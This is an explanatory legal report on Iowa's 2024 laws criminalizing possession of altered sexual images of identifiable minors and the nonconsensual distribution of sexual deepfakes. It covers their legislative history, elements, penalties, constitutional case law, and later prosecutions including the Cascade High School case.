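# Iowa's 2024 laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes

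## How Iowa came to pass the two 2024 laws

In April 2024, Iowa Governor Kim Reynolds signed two criminal laws on altered images, meaning pictures or videos made or changed so that a real, recognizable person appears nude or in a sexual act. Senate File 2243 extended the felony of possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which older statutes call "child pornography") to altered images of an identifiable minor. House File 2240 extended the crime of harassment to distributing altered images of anyone, adult or child, without that person's consent. Both laws took effect on July 1, 2024.

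Iowa calls a bill that begins in the Senate a "Senate File" (SF) and one that begins in the House a "House File" (HF). Neither bill's text mentions artificial intelligence, and both would cover a picture that someone pasted together by hand. But legislators acted because new AI software had made deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) much easier to produce.

### Real, altered and fully generated images

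American law treats sexual images of children differently depending on how a real child is involved. Some photographs and videos record abuse. Altered images, which courts often call "morphed", place a recognizable child in a sexual scene that never happened. Fully generated images are made entirely by AI and depict no identifiable person. Viewers may be unable to tell these types apart, but the Constitution does not protect them equally. The First Amendment protects most sexual material but not obscenity, which the Supreme Court defines by prurient appeal, patent offensiveness and lack of serious value. Since 1982 it has not protected CSAM either, even when the material is not obscene.

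The exception for CSAM comes from *New York v. Ferber* (1982). A Manhattan bookseller had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys in sexual acts. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscenity but convicted him under a New York statute that did not require proof of obscenity. The Supreme Court upheld that statute because of the harm to the children in the films. A film is a permanent record of the abuse, so each showing adds to the harm, and sales give producers a financial motive to abuse more children. The Court thought the value of such scenes very small, and noted that a filmmaker who needed one could cast an adult who looked younger. Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court let states also punish private possession, the offense Iowa extended in 2024.

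All of this assumes that a real child was filmed or photographed. In 1996 Congress went further and banned any image, including a computer-made one, that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The government argued that offenders use such pictures to lure children, that the pictures strengthen offenders' desires, and that prosecutors would find it increasingly hard to prove that an image was real. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that an image made without any child records no crime, that its production creates no victim, and that its link to later abuse is indirect. The Court also held that the government may not ban lawful speech because doing so makes unlawful speech easier to prosecute. Obscene images remained punishable, whether or not they showed a real child.

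The Court did not rule on altered images, which fell under a separate clause of the 1996 act that the challengers had not contested. It remarked only that such images involve the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to the films in *Ferber*. The remark did not bind later courts, but it gave state legislators a good reason to limit their laws to images of real children.

Iowa's drafters did so deliberately. Andrew Ritland, the elected prosecutor of Mahaska County, told a House subcommittee that the CSAM bill left out fully generated images "by design to ensure free speech protections are still in place", according to the local news site Vinton Today. (A later bill, House File 826, would cover them.)

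### Iowa law before July 2024

The Iowa General Assembly's *Sexual exploitation of a minor*, section 728.12 of the 2023 Iowa Code, made it a crime under subsection 3 to knowingly buy or possess an image that showed a minor taking part in a real or simulated "prohibited sexual act". Section 728.1 listed those acts, which included nudity meant to arouse a viewer. Section 728.12 did not mention altered images. If the picture put a child's face on an adult's body, a prosecutor would have had to argue that it showed a minor "engaging in" the act, even though the child had not done so.

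The 2023 Code made a first possession offense an aggravated misdemeanor, one step below a felony. By January 2024 it was apparently already a class D felony. The explanation printed with the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2049*, the first version of the CSAM bill, gives that grade and does not list it among the bill's changes.

Adults had some protection from a 2017 law against "revenge porn", the distribution of someone's intimate pictures without consent, which was part of the harassment statute, section 708.7. According to the explanation in the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2048*, the first version of the harassment bill, the offender had to intend to intimidate, annoy or alarm another person, and had to distribute "a photograph or film" showing that person nude or in a sex act, knowing that the person had not consented. A deepfake might not be covered, because it may be neither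 a photograph nor a film, and the body in it may belong to somebody else. HF 2048 addressed both problems by substituting the broader term "visual depiction" and by counting as the victim any recognizable person whose image was used to make the picture.

It is hard to say how often these gaps had stopped a prosecution. *Bills would address A.I. and manipulated images in pornography* (Hanson, 2024) reports that Ritland told legislators Iowa already had cases of altered images of children and that they were difficult to prosecute under existing law, but no count accompanied the claim. *Harassment, Use of Falsely Created Images* (Iowa General Assembly), the note on the harassment bill by the legislature's fiscal analysts, gives 658 convictions for first-degree harassment of every kind in fiscal year 2023 and concludes that nobody could estimate how many more the new definition would produce.

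### The bills in committee

Rep. Helena Hayes, a Republican from New Sharon, introduced HF 2048 and HF 2049 on January 16, 2024. In *Iowa’s new AI law is a start, but stronger regulations are needed*, Ritland (2026) wrote that he had helped draft the 2024 legislation. Vinton Today's account of the hearing supports this, describing him as working with Hayes.

A three-member subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee heard HF 2049 on January 23. Ritland described a crime that police call "sextortion", in which an offender turns an ordinary picture of a real child into a pornographic one and threatens to circulate it unless the child sends real sexual pictures. According to Ritland, the fake causes harm whether or not anyone believes it, because a frightened teenager will do a great deal to keep it from spreading.

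The only recorded objection came from Rep. Megan Srinivas, a Democrat. She wanted to be sure the bill would not apply to someone who photographs a medical problem on their own body and then draws or writes on the picture. Ritland replied that the bill was aimed at the exploitation of minors. His reply fits the bill's text, which covers an altered picture only if it appears to show a prohibited sexual act, so an annotated photograph of a rash would not count. Srinivas still withheld her support, but the two Republicans, Bill Gustoff and Charley Thomson, advanced the bill in a 2-1 vote, according to the legislative tracking site Open States (2024).

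Few lobbyists took a public position. Chuck Hurley of The FAMiLY Leader, a Christian conservative group in Iowa, gave strong support. He had chaired the House Judiciary Committee in the 1990s, when it was adapting state law to the internet. Kate Walton of the Motion Picture Association said her group was undecided and wanted a slight modification. That change was not adopted. The act Reynolds signed, the Iowa General Assembly's *Sexual Exploitation of a Minor* (2024), has the same operative wording as Hayes's HF 2049.

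The Iowa County Attorneys Association, which represents the state's prosecutors, had a lobbyist at the hearing. Its final bill list for the session, included in the state emails in American Oversight's *Public Records Request (IA-AG-24-0417)* (2024), tracks both bills up to the governor's signature but states no position on either. This is weak evidence that the association was neutral, because the attorney general's office redacted passages on its priorities before releasing the emails. Neither Vinton Today nor Hanson names any organization that opposed the bills.

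When an Iowa committee approves a member's bill, it reissues the bill under the committee's name with a new number. At the end of January, the House Judiciary Committee reissued HF 2048 as HF 2240 and HF 2049 as HF 2241. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists Sen. Kevin Alons, a Republican from the 7th district, as the only sponsor of the Senate's own CSAM bill, SF 2136. Alons introduced it on January 29, and a subcommittee that included him recommended it three days later, according to Open States' *SF 2136* (2024). On February 7, the Senate Technology Committee approved it 12-0 and renumbered it SF 2243.

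### Floor votes and signatures

LegiScan's *IA SF2243* (2024) shows that the Senate passed SF 2243 by a vote of 46-0 on March 4. Two days later, the House set aside its own bill, HF 2241, and passed the Senate bill 93-0. Because both chambers had approved the same text, the bill needed no further vote. Reynolds signed it on April 10.

The House also passed HF 2240 on March 6, and Hayes argued for the two bills together. News From The States' *Bills addressing AI-created porn, misleading content pass Iowa House* (2024) quotes her on a "dramatic rise" in the use of AI for nonconsensual pornography. She cited a June 2023 public warning from the FBI about deepfakes in sextortion schemes. She said victims often learn of the images only when someone confronts them with one, and then have little hope of getting every copy off the internet. She pointed minors to Take It Down, a free removal tool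 from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. She also told the House that Iowa had "faced this very thing already", but did not describe a case.

She also addressed the gap in the 2017 law. *Iowa House lawmakers unanimously pass bills criminalizing 'deepfake' porn* (McCullough, 2024) quotes her as saying that deepfakes are a newer form of revenge porn and that their makers do not need to obtain a compromising photograph. Rep. Mark Thompson, a Republican from Clarion, spoke of a South Carolina legislator whose son had killed himself after an extortion scheme involving sexual images, and said that minors in Iowa had been through similar schemes. Neither news account mentions a speech against the bills. At least ten states already had some restriction on deepfake pornography by then, according to McCullough.

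News From The States described the bills as making it a crime to "create" such images. That wording clearly comes from the official title of SF 2243, which includes "creation, adaptation, or modification", but the operative clauses are narrower. SF 2243 punishes buying or possessing an altered image of a minor, and HF 2240 punishes distributing an altered image of anyone.

The House approved HF 2240 by 94-0, with Srinivas voting for it (FastDemocracy, *HF 2240*, 2024). The same day, the House voted 93-1 for HF 2549, which would have added criminal charges for deceptive AI-made election material. That bill went to a Senate subcommittee and never received a Senate vote (LegiScan, *IA HF2549*, 2024).

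HF 2240's one substantial change came in the Senate and concerned the sex offender registry. Existing law required people convicted of harassment to register only if the offense was found to be sexually motivated. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2240 S-5069*, an amendment filed on March 18 by Sen. Liz Bennett, a Democrat, would have required everyone who violated the revenge-porn clause to register, regardless of age. The next day Sen. Chris Cournoyer, a Republican, filed a rival amendment, the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2240 S-5082*, which made registration automatic only for offenders aged 18 or older and also reworded the clause on consent. The difference matters most for teenagers who circulate fake nudes of classmates. These teenagers would all have had to register under Bennett's amendment, but Cournoyer's kept the sexual-motivation test for them.

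The Senate adopted Cournoyer's amendment by voice vote, so there is no record of who favored it. According to the Iowa Senate's *Senate Journal* (2024), the chair then ruled Bennett's amendment out of order, and the bill passed 49-0, with Bennett voting yes and one senator absent. Because the Senate had changed the text, the bill had to go back to the House, which accepted the amendment on March 25 and passed the bill again, 93-0, according to LegiScan's *IA HF2240* (2024). Reynolds signed it on April 19.

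Cournoyer also managed SF 2186, a related Senate bill on altered images that dealt with extortion as well as harassment, but it did not pass. It reached a House subcommittee on March 12, and the county attorneys' final list shows no later action. Sextortion had been central to the case for both laws, but neither amended Iowa's extortion statute.

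## What the two laws prohibit and how they are punished

SF 2243 changed only one offense, knowingly buying or possessing a visual depiction of a minor in a prohibited sexual act (section 728.12, subsection 3). It added a definition of "visual depiction of a minor" that, in the current text published by the Iowa General Assembly, includes any depiction "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be taking part in such an act or a simulation of one.

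"Created" covers a picture that software generates from scratch, while "adapted" and "modified" cover edits to an existing picture. Only the appearance matters, so a picture labeled as fake would still meet the definition.

### Which images of children count

A person is an identifiable minor if they were under 18 when someone made the image, and possessing that image remains a crime after they grow up. A person also qualifies if someone uses a childhood picture of them to make the image, even decades later. The definition does not cover an adult whose recent photograph someone uses to generate a younger-looking image with software.

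The person must also be recognizable by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing features", which could include a tattoo or birthmark. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is, which helps when police cannot trace the child. They still have to prove that the child exists, for instance with the source photograph from the defendant's computer. Reading "recognizable as an actual person" to include any face realistic enough to pass for a real one would cover fully generated images, which the drafters meant to leave out.

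The Iowa Legislature's *Obscenity*, chapter 728, defines "knowingly" as "being aware of the character of the matter". A person who never opened a file someone else sent would lack that awareness. It is less clear whether a defendant must know that the child is real. Someone who honestly believed that software had invented the face would have a plausible defense, and SF 2243 did not address this question.

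The exemptions cover law enforcement officers, court personnel, licensed physicians, licensed psychologists and attorneys, but only when they are performing their official duties. Parents and school staff are not included, so the text does not exempt a principal who saves a copy of a fake nude as evidence, even if prosecution is unlikely.

Many fake images of teenagers show nudity but no sex act. Under section 728.1, a minor's nudity is a prohibited sexual act only if it is "for the purpose of arousing or satisfying the sexual desires" of a possible viewer. The definition does not specify whose purpose counts. A court can consider how the photographer posed the child in a real photograph, but with a fake it would most naturally consider the maker's reason for digitally undressing the child, and an innocent reason is hard to imagine. A defendant could still claim that he wanted to humiliate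 the victim rather than arouse anyone. A prosecutor could answer that the maker need not be aroused himself, because the definition covers the desires of anyone "who may view" the image.

### Making and distributing images of children

The new definition applies only to the possession offense ("for purposes of this subsection"). The act did not change the two more serious offenses in section 728.12. Subsection 1, a class B felony, forbids causing a minor to engage in a prohibited sexual act, or a simulation of one, that someone may photograph or film. Subsection 2, a class C felony, forbids promoting material that shows "a live performance" of a minor in such an act. An altered image usually involves neither a live performance nor a minor who was caused to engage in a real or simulated act.

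The more serious offenses, in subsections 1 and 2, are hard to apply to altered images. Subsection 1 requires the offender to use a minor "to engage in" the act or its simulation. A prosecutor could argue that feeding a child's photograph into software uses the child, but the child in an altered image has not done anything. For subsection 2, the prosecutor could point out that chapter 728 defines "promote" to include manufacturing and distributing, but the subsection also requires a "live performance", which a fake lacks unless it incorporates a real recording of a child.

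In practice, prosecutors can charge makers with possession. A person who generates an image on a phone or laptop normally possesses it as soon as the file exists, and a person who sends an image usually had it first. The possession charge therefore covers nearly all makers, but it puts someone who sends a fake to an entire school in the same felony grade as someone who keeps it private. Federal law separately makes it a crime to produce an altered image of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it.

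Restitution also depends on the subsection under which a person is convicted. The Iowa Legislature's 2023 act, *Sexual Exploitation of a Minor and Utilizing a Technological Device While Stalking*, requires at least $3,000 in restitution to the victim, but only for convictions under subsections 1 and 2. A child in an altered image is therefore not guaranteed that minimum when the conviction is for possession.

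Sending the image to a minor may be an additional crime if the image meets the chapter's definition of obscene material. For an adult, a first offense is a serious misdemeanor, one grade below an aggravated misdemeanor. In 2025 the legislature added a similar offense for people under 18 who knowingly distribute obscene material to another minor.

### Sharing images without consent

HF 2240 protects adults as well as children. Its offense, in section 708.7, is a form of harassment, so prosecutors must prove "intent to intimidate, annoy, or alarm another person". They must also prove that the defendant distributed the image or caused someone else to do so. Making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it is not a crime under either 2024 law.

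The Senate made two important changes to the bill, on consent and registration. The table compares the earlier law with two Iowa Legislature texts, the version in *House File 2240* and the signed act, *Harassment* (2024).

| Element | Before July 2024 | HF 2240 as introduced | HF 2240 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image | "Photograph or film" | "Visual depiction" | "Visual depiction" |
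| Person shown | "Another person" | Also a recognizable person whose image someone used to make the picture | Same as introduced |
| Consent | Offender knows the person has not consented | Same as before | The person has not consented |
| Registration of adult offenders | Only after a finding of sexual motivation | Same as before | Automatic |

"Visual depiction" has the same broad meaning as in chapter 728, which includes digital images and any "pictorial or three-dimensional representation". The definition of the victim is narrower in one way than its counterpart in SF 2243, because it requires that someone used the person's image to make the picture. SF 2243 can cover a picture of a recognizable 16-year-old even if no image of them was used, provided they were a minor when the picture was made. The difference will rarely matter with current software, since a convincing likeness of a private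 person normally starts from a photograph.

The Iowa Legislature's *Senate Amendment to House File 2240* changed the consent requirement by replacing "knowing that" with "to which", so that the offense covers distributing a depiction "to which the other person has not consented". On its face, the prosecution now has to prove only that consent was absent, not that the defendant knew it was absent, and an honest but mistaken belief in consent is no longer an obvious defense. The practical effect is probably modest, because few people who set out to alarm somebody with a fake nude believe they have permission.

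Intent is the harder element to prove, even though an intent to annoy is enough. The wording does not clearly require that the offender mean to annoy the person in the picture, so a man who posts a fake of a woman to upset her husband arguably commits the offense. But people also share deepfakes for money, for sexual gratification or to amuse friends, and hope the victim never finds out. The law does not cover them unless a prosecutor can show that they also meant to intimidate, annoy or alarm someone. This is the largest gap in HF 2240, and it matters most for adult victims, because possessing the image is already a felony when the victim is a child.

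The Iowa Legislature's current statute, *Harassment*, defines full or partial nudity as showing any part of the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female nipple "with less than fully opaque covering". A fake showing someone in sheer clothing can meet this definition, but one showing someone in an ordinary bikini generally does not. Unlike the possession offense, harassment does not require that the nudity be meant to arouse.

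The statute makes three exceptions, for disclosures in the public interest, such as news reporting, for online services that carry what their users post, and for "a photograph or film" of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings. The legislature kept that older wording when it broadened the offense. A defendant who put a woman's face on a commercial pornographic film might argue that the performer exposed herself voluntarily. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since the woman whose face he used did not expose herself voluntarily.

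The crime is first-degree harassment, an aggravated misdemeanor punishable by up to two years of confinement and a fine of $855 to $8,540. Registration as a sex offender may well be the heavier consequence for an adult. Subsection 5 of the harassment statute exempts juveniles from registering for this offense and bars the court from making a finding on sexual motivation in their cases.

### Civil claims for altered images

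Iowa law gives less help to a victim who wants damages. Chapter 659A, enacted in 2021, lets a person sue over the disclosure of an intimate image, but the legislature wrote it with real images in mind and did not amend it in 2024. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2026), the person suing must be a "depicted individual", someone "whose body is shown in whole or in part". A face is part of a body, so the victim of a face swap might meet that test. The image must also show the genitals or certain other uncovered parts "of a depicted individual", or show that individual in sexual conduct. A typical deepfake may not meet this requirement, because the body parts belong to someone else or to no real person, and the victim took part in no sexual conduct.

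The image must also have been private. The main test, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Iowa Statutes* (2026), is whether someone created or obtained the image in circumstances where a depicted individual had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A fake made from a public social media photograph is unlikely to meet this test, so Chapter 659A probably does not cover most altered images, although a court could read "depicted individual" more broadly.

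The harassment statute lets people sue if someone falsely reports them to the police, but not if someone distributes images of them. Victims of deepfakes would have to rely on older claims such as defamation or invasion of privacy.

### Heavier sentences since 2024

The 2023 act made a first possession offense a class D felony and any later one a class C felony. SF 2243 kept these grades and applied them to altered images. It also kept a rule that counted offenses by child rather than by image, so multiple images of the same child were one offense.

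The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 150* (2025) reversed that rule, so each "pictorial representation of the same minor" is now a separate offense. Reynolds signed it on May 6, 2025, and it took effect on July 1 (BillTrack50, 2025). The act does not specify how to count a video, which could count as one representation or as thousands of frames.

In 2026 the legislature turned to leniency at sentencing. Iowa courts have three ways to put a convicted defendant on probation, all defined in the Iowa Legislature's *Deferred Judgment, Deferred or Suspended Sentence, and Probation*:

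- With a deferred judgment, the court postpones both the finding of guilt and the sentence. A defendant who completes probation has no judgment entered.
- With a deferred sentence, the court finds the defendant guilty but does not impose a sentence.
- With a suspended sentence, the court imposes a sentence but does not carry it out while the defendant obeys the conditions.

The 2023 act had already barred deferred judgments for every offense in section 728.12. HF 2515, which the Iowa General Assembly lists as approved on April 9, 2026, also barred deferred and suspended sentences. It took effect on July 1.

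Consider an adult with no earlier convictions who possesses ten altered images of one 16-year-old.

| When the offense takes place | Offenses | Longest possible prison term | Can the court order probation instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | One class D felony | 5 years | Yes |
| July 2025 | Ten class D felonies | 50 years, if the terms run consecutively | Yes |
| July 2026 | Ten class D felonies | 50 years, if the terms run consecutively | No |

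Few defendants are likely to get close to the 50-year maximum, because a judge may let the terms run at the same time, for a total of five years. All ten offenses stay in class D if the convictions come together, since the higher grade requires an earlier conviction. If the ten images had shown ten different teenagers, there would have been ten offenses even in July 2024. Possession continues for as long as a person keeps the file, so someone who made the images in 2024 and still had them in July 2026 could probably be charged under the newer rules.

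As of 2026, the law sets no minimum prison time for possession. The 2023 act requires some offenders to serve at least half of the maximum term before parole, but only if they were convicted under subsection 1. A conviction also brings supervision after the sentence ends, lasting ten years for a class D felony and life for a class C felony.

The legislature's fiscal analysts expected HF 2515 to send about 56 more people to prison. Their estimate, in the Iowa Legislature's *HF 2515*, adds the 44 people who entered probation in fiscal year 2025 for offenses under section 728.12 to the 12 who received deferred sentences. It covers all offenses under that section and does not separately count cases involving altered images. The analysts put the added cost at about $619,000 a year and called the effect on prisons minimal.

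The figure of 56 counts only one year's admissions, however, and the analysts assumed an average stay of about 18 months for a class D felony and longer for the higher grades. On those assumptions, the prison population would eventually rise by roughly 120. The analysts also expected more trials, presumably because defendants can no longer plead guilty in the hope of probation. They did not estimate the effect of plea bargaining to other charges. Harassment under HF 2240 still allows a suspended sentence, so it may be an attractive compromise when the defendant also shared the image.

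### The First Amendment and identifiable minors

SF 2243 follows federal law closely. The federal definition, in 18 U.S.C. 2256, covers a depiction "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor seems to take part in sexually explicit conduct. Both laws define an identifiable minor in the same two ways, and neither requires proof of identity. The main difference is that federal law requires at least a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, while Iowa requires nudity for the purpose of arousal. Some fake nudes may therefore be criminal only under Iowa law. The arousal requirement is important to Iowa's defense of the law because the Supreme Court has treated pictures of nudity alone as protected speech.

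The constitutional objection to punishing altered images is that no child took part in any sexual act. The Fifth Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explained in *United States v. Mecham* that altered images fall between the films in *Ferber* and the computer-made images in *Ashcroft*, because they use a real child's picture but record no abuse.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, has considered the question twice. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), it upheld a conviction for an altered image whose original showed a nude minor, according to the legal database Midpage (2014). The objection was weaker in that case because the body was a real child's.

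*United States v. Anderson* (2014) was harder because the body belonged to an adult. The defendant had put an 11-year-old girl's face on a woman in a picture of two adults having sex, and had sent it to the girl. The government argued that such images fall entirely outside the First Amendment, as other CSAM does. Turley (2014) explains that the court disagreed because the Supreme Court had since tied the exception for CSAM to images produced through the sexual abuse of children. The court still upheld the charge under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. According to Justia's *United States v. Anderson* (2014), it found that the government has a compelling interest in protecting minors from the harm that altered images do, and that it had no less restrictive way to protect this child from exploitation and psychological harm.

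*No Child Was Harmed in the Making of This Video* (2021), a law review article on the disagreement among courts, reports that the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits treat altered images as unprotected speech. Under that approach, prosecutors do not need to satisfy strict scrutiny. In *Mecham*, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that altered images harm a child's reputation and emotional health much as real CSAM does.

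*Anderson* gave Iowa's legislators good reason to think that SF 2243 would survive a court challenge. McAreavy (2023) had cited the case a few months earlier in a *Drake Law Review* article urging them to expand the statute. But the defendant in *Anderson* distributed his image and sent it to the child it depicted. SF 2243 punishes possession, and a defendant who showed the image to nobody could argue that the child suffered no harm. Iowa could reply that digital files spread easily and that banning possession prevents the harm. *Mecham*, which upheld a conviction for possession, supports that reply, but it binds no court in Iowa. Iowa's state courts do not have to follow *Anderson* either, although they would probably give it considerable weight. Iowa therefore has a strong defense of the law when someone circulates an altered image, and a somewhat weaker one when the only charge is private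 possession of a fake that uses an adult's body.

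## Charges and court cases since July 2024

The largest known case to test the 2024 laws involves Cascade High School in northeast Iowa. On March 25, 2025, school officials learned that several boys had made fake nude images of female classmates, using pictures the girls had posted on social media. The images circulated among students, but according to the radio station KHAK, the county attorney's office did not believe they had spread further.

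### The Cascade victims and their school

The victims issued a joint statement signed "Voices of the Strong 44". *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), reports that the victims were 44 girls from all grade levels. The girls said a school official had told their parents about the images and warned them not to talk about it. They expected the school to act by the next day, but many were instead "forced to sit next to the boys who sexually violated and harassed us". They said nobody had offered them counseling.

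Parents sent the school board an 11-point petition for stronger policies, and the board held a special meeting more than a month after the discovery. Konieczny reports in *Parents, students confront school board after AI generated nude photos circulate* that girls told the board the boys were still in their classes and taking part in school activities. Superintendent Dan Butler answered that a mental health counselor was available, but acknowledged that the school's own full-time counselor was a man. Parents disputed that the girls had received any meaningful help. KCRG's *‘Beyond uncomfortable’* (2025) reports that one parent said a girl had to leave class to see a counselor. A student said at the meeting that she was afraid the pictures would turn up in an employer's background check.

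Butler said existing policies already addressed parts of the petition, for example through digital citizenship classes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northeast Iowa school district investigates AI-generated nude images of students*. He declined to discuss any discipline by the school. In September, after prosecutors filed charges, the district barred any student charged with making or distributing such images from attending in person, according to WGLR's *Three charged following nude AI images in Cascade* (2025). The ban addressed the girls' main complaint nearly six months late.

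Butler also told NCMEC that "the laws are behind", but both 2024 laws had been in force for almost nine months when the school found out, and prosecutors later used them. Most of the girls' complaints were about what the school did while police were investigating, which neither law addresses.

### The 196 counts

Iowa keeps juvenile charges largely confidential, so the details come from what a victim's parent told the *Cascade Pioneer* newspaper. KDST's *AI Photo Case Involving Cascade High School Students Adjudicated in Juvenile Court* repeats that account. It lists four offenses for each victim: causing a minor to engage in a prohibited sexual act (a class B felony), promotion (class C), possession (class D) and first-degree harassment. Each of three boys reportedly faced 196 counts.

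At four counts per victim, 196 counts imply 49 victims rather than 44. The difference is probably due to timing. The girls' statement mentions their "last few months of school", so they apparently chose their name in the spring, before the number of victims was known, and police had until September to identify five more. Some victims may also have preferred not to join the statement. "At least 44 victims" is the safest description.

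Accounts also differ on the number of boys. WGLR reported that prosecutors had charged three by mid-September and expected to charge a fourth. By November, NCMEC reported four. Prosecutors probably charged the fourth boy between those dates, but public accounts of the court case cover only the original three.

The 2024 laws extended the offenses of possession and harassment to altered images, and both charges fit the reported facts. The two heavier charges are more surprising, because SF 2243 did not change those offenses. One requires a minor who was made to engage in a real or simulated act, and the other requires a live performance. Prosecutors in Dubuque County apparently thought that faking a girl's picture could meet those requirements, or at least that the argument was worth putting to a judge. The charges are weak evidence of what the law means, because prosecutors often charge an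 ambitious offense alongside a safer one that can stand if the court rejects the first.

KDST reports that the juvenile court has decided the case, but the public does not know whether the judge upheld all, some or none of the counts. County Attorney Scott Nelson said he could not discuss the findings, although the victims and their parents know the outcome.

Even if the ruling were public, it would settle little, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another and a juvenile adjudication is not a criminal conviction. An appellate opinion could settle the question, and Iowa's appellate courts publish opinions in juvenile cases, using initials instead of names. But no Iowa appellate court appears to have interpreted either 2024 law in a case about altered images. Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that the legal issues in a Pennsylvania school case would likewise be decided "on a different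 day in a different case".

### Other school cases

Prosecutors in Fremont County, in southwest Iowa, seem to have read the law more narrowly. On November 19, 2025, parents and school officials reported a fake nude image of several students. Deputies found more altered pictures on students' phones and arrested two 15-year-olds and a 16-year-old, according to *Fremont County Sheriff’s Office Reports Multiple Juvenile Arrests* (Hanson, 2025). Each faced six counts of first-degree harassment and five or six class D felony counts of sexual exploitation. Two also faced one count of disseminating obscene material, and none faced a class B or class C felony.

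The sheriff's announcement cites section 709.15 of the Iowa Code, which covers exploitation by counselors, therapists and school employees. This looks like a mistake for section 728.12, under which possession is a class D felony. It is unclear whether each felony count represents a victim or an image, because SF 150 had by then made every image a separate offense. The three went to a juvenile detention center, and no outcome is public.

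Police in Cedar Falls arrested a 14-year-old boy in early June 2026 after an investigation that began on May 11. He faces one charge of sexual exploitation of a minor and another of possessing "media exploiting a minor", according to *14 Year-Old Arrested for AI Porn Creation* (Suhr, 2026). The separate exploitation charge suggests that prosecutors may be trying one of the heavier offenses again, but the report does not give its grade. The boy went home with a parent after booking, and his case has no public outcome either.

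These differences matter most for a student who has turned 18. An adult who did what the Cascade boys allegedly did could face up to 25 years in prison on a single class B felony count in one county, but up to five years on a class D count in another.

In spring 2024, parents in the central Iowa town of Nevada learned that AI-made nude images of students were circulating at the high school. The district told them there was little it could do, and local police opened an investigation, according to the television station Local 5. Prosecutors could not use the 2024 laws against anyone for sharing the images before July 1, but a person who knowingly kept one after that date could still have committed the possession offense.

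### Cases against adults

Federal prosecutors have brought most of the known cases against adults.

| Defendant | Court | Offenses | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grundy Center man | State | Possession | Charged (reported July 1, 2026) |
| Former Dubuque teacher | Federal | Six counts, including attempted exploitation of minors and possession | Charged (indictment unsealed May 2026) |
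| Sioux City man | Federal | Possession | Pleaded guilty on May 13, 2026 |
| Former Iowa State University student | Federal | Receipt of CSAM and 11 counts of cyberstalking | Sentenced to 15 years on July 8, 2026 |

The Grundy Center man appears to be the only adult publicly known to face an Iowa charge over altered images. Investigators say his phone held a Facebook picture of a clothed 8-year-old girl, which he allegedly altered, and similar images of other children (Suhr, 2026, *Man Awaiting Sexual Abuse Trial Found with Child Porn*). The original photograph should make it easier to prove that the child is real. Suhr does not mention any distribution, so the case could test the constitutional objection to punishing private possession.

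The Sioux City conviction seems to rest on altered images. Investigators found 1,025 illegal images on the man's devices, all of which he had made from social media pictures of children, according to *Sioux City Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Child Pornography* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa. He faces up to 20 years in prison.

City police were separately investigating whether he had made explicit images of female coworkers and distributed them at work. HF 2240 could apply if he distributed them after the law took effect and had the required intent. The federal announcement mentions no harassment charge. A state prosecutor may see little point in pursuing a two-year misdemeanor against someone who already faces a long federal sentence, but that would leave the coworkers without a conviction for what happened to them. There appears to be no public record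 of an adult convicted under HF 2240 for distributing an altered image.

The former Iowa State student created AI images of real girls, and the case involved 13 victims under 18, according to *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa. He also sent the victims' locations to people he had asked to stalk and rape them. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Former ISU Student Gets 15 Years for Cyberstalking, Child Pornography* (2026) adds that he pleaded guilty. Because the case also involved cyberstalking, his 15-year sentence is a poor guide to the likely sentence for altered images alone.

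The role of altered images in the case against the Dubuque teacher is less clear. Beard (2026), in *Iowa teacher accused of having AI-generated child sexual abuse materials of students*, attributes the claim about AI images of local students to police, while Stein (2026), in *KXEL Morning News for Thu. Jul. 23, 2026*, attributes it to the indictment. The official summary from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Dubuque Resident Charged with Child Exploitation Offenses* (2026), does not mention AI, so none of the six counts necessarily depends on an altered image. The charges carry a minimum of 15 years and a maximum of 120 years in prison. The school board accepted the teacher's resignation in July 2026.

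State prosecutors may drop their charges when federal prosecutors take over a case. North Iowa Now (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Mitchell County attorney dropped 15 state possession counts against a man at the request of the U.S. Attorney's Office, which had indicted him. That case did not involve AI, but the same practice in AI cases would give Iowa's courts fewer chances to interpret SF 2243.

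### How cases reach police and where they stall

Many cases start when an online platform reports suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline, the national reporting system. NCMEC passes the report to a regional task force, which in Iowa is the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force. The state's Division of Criminal Investigation runs the task force, which refers cases to local police or sheriffs. KILJ's *Federal Investigation Leads to Arrest of Southeast Iowa Man* describes an ordinary example that did not involve AI. The messaging app Kik reported a user to NCMEC, and an investigation by the task force and the Henry County sheriff led to state charges.

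The Dubuque teacher's case followed this route. City police received it from the task force on April 2, 2025, according to the Dubuque Police Department's *Dubuque Police Investigate Sexual Exploitation Case* (2025). The indictment became public more than 13 months later.

The Cascade and Fremont County cases came to light through the schools, although some Cascade parents also reported to NCMEC. Platforms often detect CSAM by comparing files with a database of known images, which will not include a picture that a student has just altered. Police may therefore depend on a teenager telling an adult.

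The Cascade investigation was slow partly because of the records it needed. Dubuque County Sheriff Joe Kennedy told Iowa Public Radio that officers had to obtain large amounts of data through subpoenas and search warrants and then search through it. Some technology companies take months to respond. Foreign companies can refuse a U.S. subpoena, and Kennedy cited an app based in Canada as an example. Cascade police also complained to the school board that communication had been "averted or slow coming" and needed to improve.

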